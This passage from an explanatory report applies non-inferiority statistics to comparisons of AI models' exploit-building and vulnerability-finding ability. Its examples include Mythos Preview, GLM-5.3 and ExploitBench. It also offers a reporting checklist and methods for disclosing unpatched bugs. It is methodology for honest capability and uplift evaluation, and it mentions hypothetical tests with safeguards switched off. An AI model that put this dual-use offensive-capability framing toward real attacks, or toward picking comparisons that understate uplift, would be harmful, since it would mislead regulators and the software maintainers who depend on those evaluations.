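Drug companies and their statisticians have disputed the second step. In comments on FDA's 2010 draft, EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, called M2 subjective and said that meeting M1 should be enough to show that a drug works. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that FDA's final text gave no new definition. EFSPI has a point if the only question is whether a drug beats a placebo, but a buyer replacing one model with another needs an M2, because a model that passes at M1 might have lost nearly all of the comparator's advantage. The buyer can make M2 less subjective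 by showing the costs behind it.

A buyer also needs a reason to accept any loss. Fleming (2007) describes the typical case as a new treatment that offers some other advantage and must be shown to have efficacy that is not "unacceptably worse" than the standard. A model's advantage could be that it is cheaper, runs on a company's own computers or refuses less often. Without such an advantage, a buyer should choose the model that finds more vulnerabilities.

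FDA's 2016 guidance remains in force. Medical journals use an extension of the CONSORT reporting checklist for noninferiority trials. It first appeared as *Reporting of noninferiority and equivalence randomized trials* (2006), and EQUATOR Network's *Update to CONSORT checklist for reporting noninferiority and equivalence trials* (2013) lists the revised version by Piaggio, Elbourne and colleagues. Researchers following the checklist state the margin and the reason for it, and say whether the patients and the comparator treatment resemble those in the trials that established the comparator's effect.

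### When the old effect no longer holds

That last item matters because M1 is an assumption about the new study. FDA gives the example of a trial with a margin of 10 that rules out a shortfall of 10. If the comparator's true effect in that trial was smaller than 10, the new drug might have no effect and still pass.

Anthropic's Firefox test shows how badly this could go wrong with models. Mythos Preview built full exploits in 72.4% of trials, but only 4.4% after Anthropic removed two bugs. An evaluator might have taken 72.4% as the established effect, set M2 at half of it, about 36 points, and then tested a cheap model on the remaining bugs. That model could have passed easily without building a single full exploit, because it would have trailed Mythos Preview by only about 4 points.

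Evaluators can usually avoid this problem by adding the older model as a third arm. Nobody is harmed when an outdated model fails to find bugs, so the ethical objection to a placebo group does not apply. The third arm measures the comparator's lead over the older model under the study's own conditions. If the comparator doesn't clearly beat the older model, the study can't support a claim of non-inferiority, however close the results of the other two arms are.

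### How sloppy and easy tests make models look alike

Careless work usually hides differences between models, which hurts researchers trying to show superiority but helps those trying to show non-inferiority.

Suppose a comparator truly succeeds in 60% of attempts and a new model in 40%, and the margin is 15 points. The new model should fail the test. But if the scaffold crashes in half of all runs at random, the rates become 30% and 20%, and the gap shrinks to 10 points. A judge that wrongly accepts half of the failed attempts also shrinks the gap to 10 points, by raising the rates to 80% and 70%. With 1,000 attempts per model, the interval for the difference runs from about −14 to −6 points either way, which is within the margin, so the new model passes.

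Crashes that affect both arms make the results for all assigned runs look more alike, which can make a worse model appear non-inferior. A claim of non-inferiority should therefore hold both for all runs as assigned and for completed runs only. The evaluator should also have reviewers check a sample of the accepted findings from each arm.

Tests that are too easy are harder to notice, because nothing has gone wrong. Ho (2026) describes in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* how nearly saturated benchmarks hid a gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview that harder tests then revealed.

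Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3, the open-weight model it released in August 2026, follow a similar pattern. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. If both models tried each of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks once, the confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1.9 to +3.3 points, so GLM-5.3 is non-inferior even with a strict margin of 2 points. But on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

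There are two plausible explanations. The CyberGym tasks that both models fail may be nearly impossible or faulty, which would leave little room for the better model to score higher. The tests also measure different skills. CyberGym mainly tests whether a model can find an input that crashes a program, while ExploitBench also tests whether it can work out what an attacker could do with the flaw. GLM-5.3 may match Mythos 5 at the first task but not at the second.

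*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) shows where a test stops separating models. It records 16 steps towards a complete attack on V8, from running the flawed line of code to running any code the attacker chooses. Eight public models reached the flawed code on nearly every bug, so counting only that step would make them look equal. Just one public model completed an attack, on one bug and only in its vendor's own scaffold, so nearly all of them would also look equal if only complete attacks counted. The public models differ mostly in the steps between. Mythos Preview completed attacks on 18 of the 41 bugs in the shared scaffold, which shows that the last step can separate models when at least one is strong enough.

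### How small losses add up

Suppose a team's model finds 20 flaws per program, and the team accepts any cheaper replacement that finds at most three fewer. The first replacement finds 17 and passes. The second is compared with the first, so it passes with 14, and two further replacements bring the total down to 8. Every test was sound, but the team now finds fewer than half as many flaws as it did originally. Medical researchers call this gradual decline biocreep.

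Setting M2 at half of the comparator's effect does not prevent the advantage over the fuzzers from shrinking with successive replacements. If each new model keeps half of its predecessor's advantage, only an eighth of the original advantage is left after three replacements.

With a 95% interval, a model whose true shortfall equals the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing by chance. If a team tests ten such models, the probability that at least one passes is about 22%.

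The remedy is to compare every candidate with the original model or the best one so far, not just with the latest one to pass. Providers retire old models, so at least one fixed comparator should be an open-weight model that the evaluator can store.

Small uplifts can also add up in safety claims, so one solution is to treat H as a total allowance measured from a fixed baseline. If the allowance is 5 points and one release uses 4, the next release has 1 point left, even if it is only slightly better than the previous model.

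### GLM-5.3 against Mythos Preview

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a study for Anthropic. They concluded that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits without human help. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (13.7%).

The difference, GLM-5.3 minus Mythos Preview, is −1.5 points. If all the attempts are independent, its standard error is:

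SE = √[(0.122 × 0.878 + 0.137 × 0.863) / 410] = 0.023, or 2.3 points

The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or −6.1 to +3.1. It includes zero, so the comparison does not show that either model is better.

Whether GLM-5.3 is non-inferior depends on the margin. Suppose an older model would have scored zero on the same test. Mythos Preview's lead over it would then be 13.7 points, with an interval from 10.3 to 17.0. M1 is the low end of that interval, 10.3 points, and M2 is 5.2 points, which requires GLM-5.3 to keep at least half of M1. The interval for the difference between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview extends to −6.1, beyond −5.2, so the study does not show that GLM-5.3 is non-inferior at M2. GLM-5.3 passes at M1, but that only means it is better than the older model, which is already clear from its 50 successes against none.

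The counts support the claim that GLM-5.3 comes close to Mythos Preview at this task, but not the claim that the two are equal or that GLM-5.3 keeps at least half of Mythos Preview's lead.

#### The older model's score

A score of zero is a reasonable guess for Claude Opus 4.6, since Anthropic put its success rate for building exploits without human help close to 0%. On ExploitBench, Cheng and colleagues ran three trials per bug in each of two versions of the shared scaffold, and none of the older models completed an attack in its 246 attempts. A model with that record could still have a true success rate of up to about 1.2%. Subtracting that rate would lower M1 to about 9.1 points and M2 to about 4.6, and GLM-5.3 would still fail.

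Setting the margin from a different benchmark, ExploitGym, would change the answer. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and its main test allows two hours per task, with some of the usual defences switched off. Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15 tasks and Mythos Preview on 157. Mythos Preview's lead is therefore 15.8 points, and if the tasks are independent, the low end of its interval is 13.2. Half of that gives a margin of 6.6 points, which GLM-5.3's interval would pass. But the lead was measured on other targets under other rules, and there is good reason to doubt that it carries over. The sound solution is to give Opus 4.6 the same 410 attempts.

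#### The number of tasks

The figure of 410 probably comes from ten attempts at each of ExploitBench's 41 bugs. If so, the attempts are clustered by bug, and the effective sample size is closer to 41 than to 410.

Comparing the models bug by bug would narrow the interval for the difference if both succeed on the same bugs at similar rates, and widen it if each succeeds on bugs the other misses.

Clustering also affects the margin. Suppose Mythos Preview's 56 successes came from five of ten attempts on each of eight bugs and two of ten on each of another eight, with none on the other 25. Counting each bug as one observation, instead of each attempt, would lower the low end of its lead over a model that scores zero from 10.3 points to 7.4. A margin set at half that low end would shrink from 5.2 points to 3.7, which would be stricter for GLM-5.3.

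The conditions may also have differed from those of the published benchmark. At 13.7% per attempt, three attempts at each of 41 bugs would produce about 17 successes. Mythos Preview completed attacks on 18 different bugs in Lee and Brumley's main test, and it probably succeeded more than once on some of them. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but it is another reason not to reuse the older model's result of zero from that test.

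#### How many attempts would be enough

Power is the chance that a study will show a claim that is in fact true. For a non-inferiority test, the number of attempts needed per model for 80% power is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (M − d)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, M is the margin, and d is the true shortfall of the new model. The formula assumes independent attempts. With success rates of about 13%, it gives:

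| Margin | Attempts per model if the two are equally good | Attempts per model if the new one is truly 1.5 points worse |
|---|---|---|
| 10.3 points | 170 | 220 |
| 5.2 points | 660 | 1,290 |
| 3 points | 1,960 | 7,480 |
| 2 points | 4,420 | 61,000 |

If the two models were equally good, a study with 410 attempts per model would have about a 60% chance of showing non-inferiority at a margin of 5.2 points, and one with 660 would have an 80% chance. If GLM-5.3 is 1.5 points worse, as estimated, an 80% chance would require about 1,290 attempts per model. Halving the margin would quadruple the number of attempts needed if the models were equally good, and increase it by much more if GLM-5.3 were 1.5 points worse.

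The first column also applies to a claim of no meaningful uplift, with H in place of M. For the invented harm margin of 2 points, a developer would need more than 4,000 attempts with each model.

These attempts are expensive. gentic.news puts the cost of Mythos Preview's ExploitBench run at $36,428, which is about $890 per attempt if the run made one attempt at each bug, or about $150 if it made six. At those rates, going from 410 attempts to 660 would add between $37,000 and $222,000 for Mythos Preview alone. An evaluator with that much money would do better to spend it on new bugs than on more attempts at the same 41.

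#### Budgets

Lee and Brumley limited the number of turns rather than spending because a spending limit would penalise models whose providers charge more, and prices in their study differed about tenfold. They rejected a time limit because it would penalise models on slow servers. In ExploitGym, the number of turns models completed within two hours varied about eightfold.

These are good reasons if the aim is to measure what a model can do, but a buyer still needs the comparison in dollars. Mythos Preview's ExploitBench run cost about 12 times as much as GPT-5.5's. In Echo's scans, GLM-5.3 cost about a fourteenth as much as Mythos 5.1.

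Suppose one attempt by Mythos Preview costs as much as ten by GLM-5.3. Mythos Preview has a 13.7% chance of exploiting a randomly chosen bug in one attempt. GLM-5.3's chance in ten attempts could be between 12.2%, if it always succeeds on the same five bugs and never on the other 36, and 73%, if its chance is the same on every bug. If the figure is above 13.7%, GLM-5.3 is more likely to succeed for the same cost, even though it has not been shown to be non-inferior per attempt. Knowing how many different bugs each model exploited would narrow the range a great deal.

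More time can also change the gap. Baptista and Chen report that in a timed test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and Mythos 5 completed 181. In six hours, GLM-5.3 completed 130 and Mythos 5 completed 247. The gap grew from 76 tasks to 117, so GLM-5.3 would have been within a margin of 100 tasks at two hours but outside it at six. A claim of non-inferiority therefore holds only for the budgets at which it has been tested.

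#### Exploits, discovery and the attacker's alternative

ExploitBench measures how well a model builds exploits, not how well it discovers bugs. The model receives a description of the bug and the patch that fixes it. The patch shows which lines were wrong, so the model does not have to search for the flaw. Even clear non-inferiority on this benchmark would be little evidence that GLM-5.3 finds as many unknown bugs as Mythos Preview. Testing that would require a separate study with its own non-inferiority margin, measured in confirmed findings.

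Mythos Preview may be the wrong model to compare GLM-5.3 with when estimating uplift. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, whereas anyone can download GLM-5.3, a 320-billion-parameter model whose weights Z.ai published under a permissive licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Without GLM-5.3, most attackers would have used an earlier open-weight model such as Kimi K3. CAISI scored Kimi K3 at 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

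If such a model would have scored zero in the 410 attempts, GLM-5.3's uplift over it is 12.2 points, with an interval from 9.0 to 15.4. A developer could use the same 50 successes to argue that the uplift over Mythos Preview is below 5 points, since the interval for that uplift has an upper end of 3.1. Both calculations are correct, but only the first measures what changed for an attacker who never had access to Mythos Preview.

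## Reporting the comparison

GLM-5.3's 50 successful attacks are a large uplift over one model and almost none over another. Readers can tell which claim matters to them only if the evaluator describes the whole comparison. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the main guideline for reporting randomised medical trials, opens with the statistician Douglas Altman's remark that "readers should not have to infer what was probably done".

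### The checklist

An evaluator can fill in these fifteen items, most of them from the plan and the logs.

| | Item | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question, and the decision that depends on it | A good comparison for a buyer may be useless to a regulator |
| 2 | The estimand, including how refusals count | Different rules for refusals can produce different winners |
| 3 | Each arm's model version, scaffold, settings, safeguards and dates | Providers change models and scaffolds without changing the name |
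| 4 | Hours and money spent tuning each arm | A neglected baseline makes the new model look better |
| 5 | The budget in at least two units, both the limit and the amount spent | Equal tokens can mean very unequal dollars |
| 6 | Yield curves for both arms | The leader may change with the budget |
| 7 | How the evaluator chose the programs, and what earlier tools had searched | Some programs favour one model |
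| 8 | Hints, and access to the internet or version history | Recognising a flaw in one function is easier than finding it in a repository |
| 9 | Triage rules, and reviewers' hours for each arm | More checking can confirm more bugs |
| 10 | All runs, including failed, refused and repeated ones | Leaving out failures raises the success rate |
| 11 | Reports submitted, checked, confirmed, rejected and unresolved, and the overlap between arms | "Found" can refer to any of these stages |
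| 12 | The difference between arms, with its interval and the number of programs | A lead may be luck |
| 13 | The margin and the reason for it | "Similar" means nothing without one |
| 14 | Departures from the plan, with dates and reasons | Evaluators can change the rules after seeing the results |
| 15 | Who paid, who could edit the text, and other conflicts of interest | Sellers of models and of scaffolds prefer different results |

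For item 3, even a specific model name may not identify the version tested. McFadyen and colleagues note that AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview, and that the newer was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. Anyone comparing another model with "Mythos Preview" would need to say which version they meant.

Item 5 includes the amount spent as well as the limit because equal limits can lead to very different spending, as they did in David and Gervais's rediscovery test.

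### What existing rules cover

Several documents cover parts of this list. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They write that extending the standard to cybersecurity would be fairly straightforward.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how developers can meet their safety duties under the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the code is voluntary.

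*Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside evaluators. The Network's members are nine countries and the EU.

| | Budget | Baseline | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONSORT 2025 | No item on cost, though a drug's dose belongs in the description of the treatment | The comparator in enough detail to repeat, and as researchers actually delivered it | No item |
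| STREAM | The maximum time or tokens, for full credit | Human results, or another comparison with an explanation | Prompts, tools, scaffold, sampling settings and attempts to get around safeguards |
| EU code | Enough computing power for long runs and reruns | Another model, if the developer claims to be "similarly safe" | State-of-the-art methods, at least matching those of the relevant attackers |
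| Network guidance | Reasoning effort, and a balance between thoroughness and cost | Human or AI baselines, depending on the purpose | Every change to the prompts and settings, with its reason and effect |

CONSORT is most thorough about what happened during a study. Researchers following it report how many patients they assigned, treated and analysed in each group, why any dropped out, and what changed after the trial began. They also state the funder's role. For non-inferiority trials, Hopewell and colleagues tell researchers to keep using the 2012 extension until it is aligned with the new checklist. The extension adds the non-inferiority margin and the reason for choosing it. Neither the checklist nor the extension was written for computing budgets, so an evaluator has to add those.

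STREAM is closer to the subject. Evaluators can score each criterion as 1, 0.5 or 0, and a report that describes its prompts, tools and scaffold but gives no token limit gets at most 0.5 for elicitation. STREAM covers the limit but not the number of tokens used, and it has no criterion for giving a comparison model the same budget or tuning. A developer could therefore score well while comparing its new model with a badly tuned old one.

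Under the Network's guidance, graders should always judge all models' answers in the same way, but prompts may differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do. This supports letting each model use the scaffold that suits it, although the guidance doesn't cover agents or studies of human uplift. Its recommended starting split, with 70–80% of the test items for tuning and 20–30% for the final result, fits bug hunting poorly. With 30 programs, only six to nine would be left for the result, too few for a narrow interval. The Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of items matters more.

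The EU code requires evaluations to be reproducible, and to be valid both within the test and outside it. It also requires independent external evaluators. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer is exempt from this second requirement if it can't appoint a qualified evaluator, or if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Being "similarly safe" is a claim of equivalence that depends partly on comparable benchmark scores. Without an interval and a margin (items 12 and 13), a developer could support that claim with a benchmark too small or too easy to separate the models. BCLP, a law firm, notes that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety report before putting a model on the market, so the office can ask for the missing figures even when the public can't.

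American guidance is still changing. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, AI 800-2, on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The Network's guidance builds on that draft. On 24 November, NIST asked for comments on a second draft, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). (SI, for "super intelligence", is the US government's current term for AI.) Evaluators should compare their forms with the final version when it appears.

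CONSORT, STREAM and the Network's guidance all lack items for yield curves, reviewers' hours in each arm and the overlap between two sets of findings, so those items have to come from the checklist above.

Reporting rules seem to make reports more complete. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 medical trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT published more complete reports on 25 of 27 checklist items, although better journals may be more likely to endorse it. But complete reporting doesn't make a study good. A developer can satisfy every STREAM criterion with a badly flawed test, as long as readers can see the flaws.

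### A completed form

In this invented study, a developer is deciding whether to release a new model to everyone. An outside evaluator compares it with the best public model.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Question | Would a general release give attackers meaningful help in finding vulnerabilities? |
| 2. Estimand | Difference in average confirmed findings per program, with $1,000 per program for searching. Findings made before a refusal count. |
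| 3. Arms | Both models at their versions of 1 October 2026, at high reasoning effort, with public safeguards on. Each has its own tuned scaffold. |
| 4. Tuning | 40 hours and $5,000 for each model, on six programs outside the study |
| 5. Budget | $1,000 per program, all of it spent. Average tokens per program: new model 310 million, public model 620 million. |
| 6. Yield at $100, $300 and $1,000 | New model: 1.1, 2.6 and 5.0 findings per program. Public model: 1.4, 2.5 and 3.8. Both curves were still rising. |
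| 7. Programs | 24 drawn at random from 310 open-source programs, after excluding 102 that did not build. No known AI scans in the past year. |
| 8. Hints | None. The models received the whole repository, without its history or internet access. |
| 9. Triage | Two reviewers for each distinct finding, 25 minutes each, without knowing which model reported it. New model 140 hours, public model 175 hours. |
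| 10. Runs | New model: 480 started, 431 finished, 35 hit a limit, 14 refused. Public model: 960 started, 872 finished, 36 hit a limit, 52 refused. |
| 11. Findings | New model: 310 reports describing 168 distinct findings, of which 120 confirmed, 41 rejected and 7 unresolved. Public model: 402 reports describing 210, of which 91 confirmed, 108 rejected and 11 unresolved. Both found 52 of the confirmed bugs. |
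| 12. Result | New model ahead by 1.2 findings per program, 95% interval 0.2 to 2.2, from 24 paired differences |
| 13. Margin | A gain below 1.0 finding per program counts as harmless, because maintainers said they could fix that many more. |
| 14. Departures | A debugger broke on day 3. The evaluator repaired it and reran two programs for both models. |
| 15. Funding | The new model's developer paid. It saw the text two weeks early but could not change it. |

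Readers can check much of this form with simple arithmetic. The runs in item 10 add up to the totals, and across 24 programs, the new model's 120 findings average 5.0 per program and the public model's 91 average 3.8. The unresolved findings can't reverse the result. If all 11 of the public model's unresolved findings were real and none of the new model's were, the new model would still lead by 0.75 findings per program. In the opposite case, it would lead by 1.5.

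Readers can also use the form to answer questions that the evaluator did not ask. At $100 an hour, checking cost $14,000 for the new model and $17,500 for the public one. Adding the $24,000 search cost for each model gives about $317 per confirmed finding for the new model and $456 for the public one. A company that already uses the public model can see that the new one found 68 bugs that the public one missed.

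### A weak and a strong statement of the result

A developer might announce the result like this:

> Our new model found 120 confirmed vulnerabilities in 24 widely used programs, 32% more than the leading public model.

The numbers are correct, but the statement leaves out the budget, so nobody could guess that the public model was ahead at $100. Nor could a reader tell that the true lead might be as small as 0.2 findings per program. A stronger version fits in one paragraph:

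> With a search budget of $1,000 per program, the new model found an average of 5.0 confirmed vulnerabilities and the best public model found 3.8, a difference of 1.2 (95% interval 0.2 to 2.2, from 24 randomly chosen programs). At $100 the public model found slightly more, and both models were still finding new bugs at $1,000. Engineers spent 40 hours tuning a scaffold for each model, and neither model received hints. The same reviewers checked both sets of findings without knowing which model had reported them. We decided in advance that a gain below 1.0 would be harmless, and the study does not show that the gain is below 1.0. The new model's developer paid for the study.

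The stronger version would still suit a press release. It is less exciting, but a rival could not easily make it look misleading by publishing the rest of the data.

### Reading the result for a release decision

The comparison measures the new model's marginal uplift, but a release decision also needs a test of its maximum capability. Suppose a second team turns off the new model's safeguards and spends up to $20,000 on each of six well-defended programs. The developer has decided in advance that taking over any of them without human help would be dangerous, and the model takes over one.

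| | No takeover in the maximum-capability test | At least one takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Study shows the gain is below 1.0 | Release normally | Protect the model from theft, warn defenders, and check the total gain since a fixed older baseline before release |
| Study does not show this | Test more programs and larger budgets before release | Restrict access, strengthen the safeguards and test again |

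The invented model belongs in the bottom-right box, even though its measured lead was only 1.2 bugs. The interval includes a lead of 2.2, and the study ran with public safeguards on, so someone who got around them might gain more. The comparison also counted bugs, while the second test measured complete attacks, so a small gain in bugs found is weak evidence of a small gain in complete attacks.

The yield curves show who would benefit from a release. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at small budgets show what attackers with few resources could do, while results at large budgets apply to well-funded ones. An attacker with $100 per program would do slightly better with the existing public model. The study gives no estimate for an attacker with $20,000 per program, because it stopped at $1,000, when both curves were still rising. The developer should commission a comparison at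 the larger budget before relying on the public model as evidence that a release would change little.

McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to say which results would have changed their conclusion, how long people had to interpret the results before deployment, and whether there were notable disagreements about what the results meant. All three are worth adding to a release report. For example, a regulator should know if the evaluators had two days to read 712 bug reports and one evaluator objected to the interpretation.

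### Reporting bugs that nobody has fixed

Publishing a full list of findings would help attackers until maintainers fix the bugs. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. Evaluators have four ways to give outsiders something to check in the meantime.

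| Method | What an outsider can check | What the outsider must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | That a document published later already existed, word for word, on the date of the commitment | Everything in the document, until publication |
| Delayed disclosure | Whether the bug is real and how serious it is | Which model found it, with what help and at what cost |
| Aggregate tables | The averages, intervals and costs | The entries in the tables |
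| Independent auditor | Who checked the private evidence, and what they concluded | The auditor's skill and independence |

#### Hash commitments

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one letter of the file gives a completely different string. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the file or build a second file that matches it. An evaluator can therefore publish the string now and the file later, and anyone can run the function on the file to confirm that it hasn't changed since the string was published.

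One of the bugs Carlini and colleagues reported was in a virtual machine monitor, the software that lets several virtual computers share one physical machine. The bug let a program inside a virtual computer write to memory outside it. The researchers did not name the product, but they printed a 56-character hash of a document and promised to reveal the document after the maintainers had fixed the flaw. They computed the hash with SHA-3, a standard family of hash functions.

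A hash does not show that a bug is real, and an evaluator could commit to 100 doubtful reports and later reveal only the ten that turned out well. The evaluator should therefore hash every report from both arms before triage and publish all the hashes together (712 in the invented study). Readers could then count how many reports the evaluator never revealed and ask why. The evaluator should also hash the analysis plan and the list of programs before the first run, so that readers can later check that neither changed.

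An attacker could guess the contents of a short report by hashing thousands of sentences of the form "overflow in this function of that program" and looking for a match. Adding a long random string to each report before hashing it makes this impractical. The evaluator publishes the string along with the report.

#### Delayed disclosure

Anthropic promised to publish the document behind each hash within 135 days (90 plus 45) of reporting the bug to the software's maintainers. For a bug reported on the day of the announcement, 7 April, the deadline was 20 August 2026.

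The disclosure period starts when the maintainer receives the report, so a finding still waiting for human review has no deadline. A comparison should also set a date for publishing the status of every finding in both arms, even if some details must stay secret. Otherwise the public record will consist mostly of bugs that were quick to check and fix, and the model that found more of those will look better than it is.

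#### Aggregate tables

An evaluator can publish the results for each program under a code name, such as "Program 7", with both models' confirmed findings, costs and hours of review. Outsiders can then use the 24 pairs of numbers alone to recalculate the difference and its interval, and to check whether one program accounted for most of the lead.

Code names don't hide a program if other details identify it. A row for "a video decoder in C with two million lines" may identify the target, and attackers who saw a count of three unfixed critical bugs would know where to look. The evaluator can put language and size in a separate table of group totals, and delay publishing severity counts for small groups.

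#### Independent auditors

STREAM lets developers omit sensitive details from a public report if they share those details with an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and publish that party's statement. For a bug-finding comparison, the independent party should see the logs from both arms, the providers' bills, and both the confirmed and the rejected findings.

The auditor can check a random sample of the confirmed bugs instead of repeating the whole study. The two models in the example found 159 different confirmed bugs. If 14 of those were false, a random sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. An auditor who reproduced all 30 could be reasonably confident that fewer than one in ten of the confirmed bugs were false. The auditor must choose the sample, because an evaluator would be tempted to supply the most convincing cases.

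A useful audit statement lists what the auditor examined, how many findings they reproduced, what failed, and who paid for the audit. A statement such as "An independent expert reviewed our results" gives readers almost nothing to rely on.

### When full reporting costs too much

Much of the reporting cost that small teams may object to is really the cost of running a fair comparison. In the invented study, the evaluator had to spend $17,500 checking the public model's findings to get a result at all, and recording the hours added almost nothing to that cost. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their own standard and found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. Still, the Network acknowledges that nobody has settled which practices evaluators with few resources should put first.

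Some items do take extra work, especially auditing, hashing and preparing safe public tables. A team that can't manage the full checklist should report at least these six things:

1. The exact version, scaffold and main settings of both models, and the time spent tuning each.
2. The amount each arm spent, in dollars and tokens, including failed runs.
3. How the team chose the programs, and what hints the models received.
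4. The number of reports each arm submitted, and how many of those the reviewers checked and confirmed.
5. The difference between the arms, its interval and the number of programs.
6. Who paid, and what changed after the study began.

If the team checked only a random sample of each arm's reports, it should give a wider interval than if it had checked them all. If it tested only one compute budget, it should name that budget in the same sentence as the result.

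The most useful addition to Anthropic's report on its April crash test would have been one line giving each model's token use and cost in dollars. Anthropic could have published it without revealing anything about an unpatched bug.
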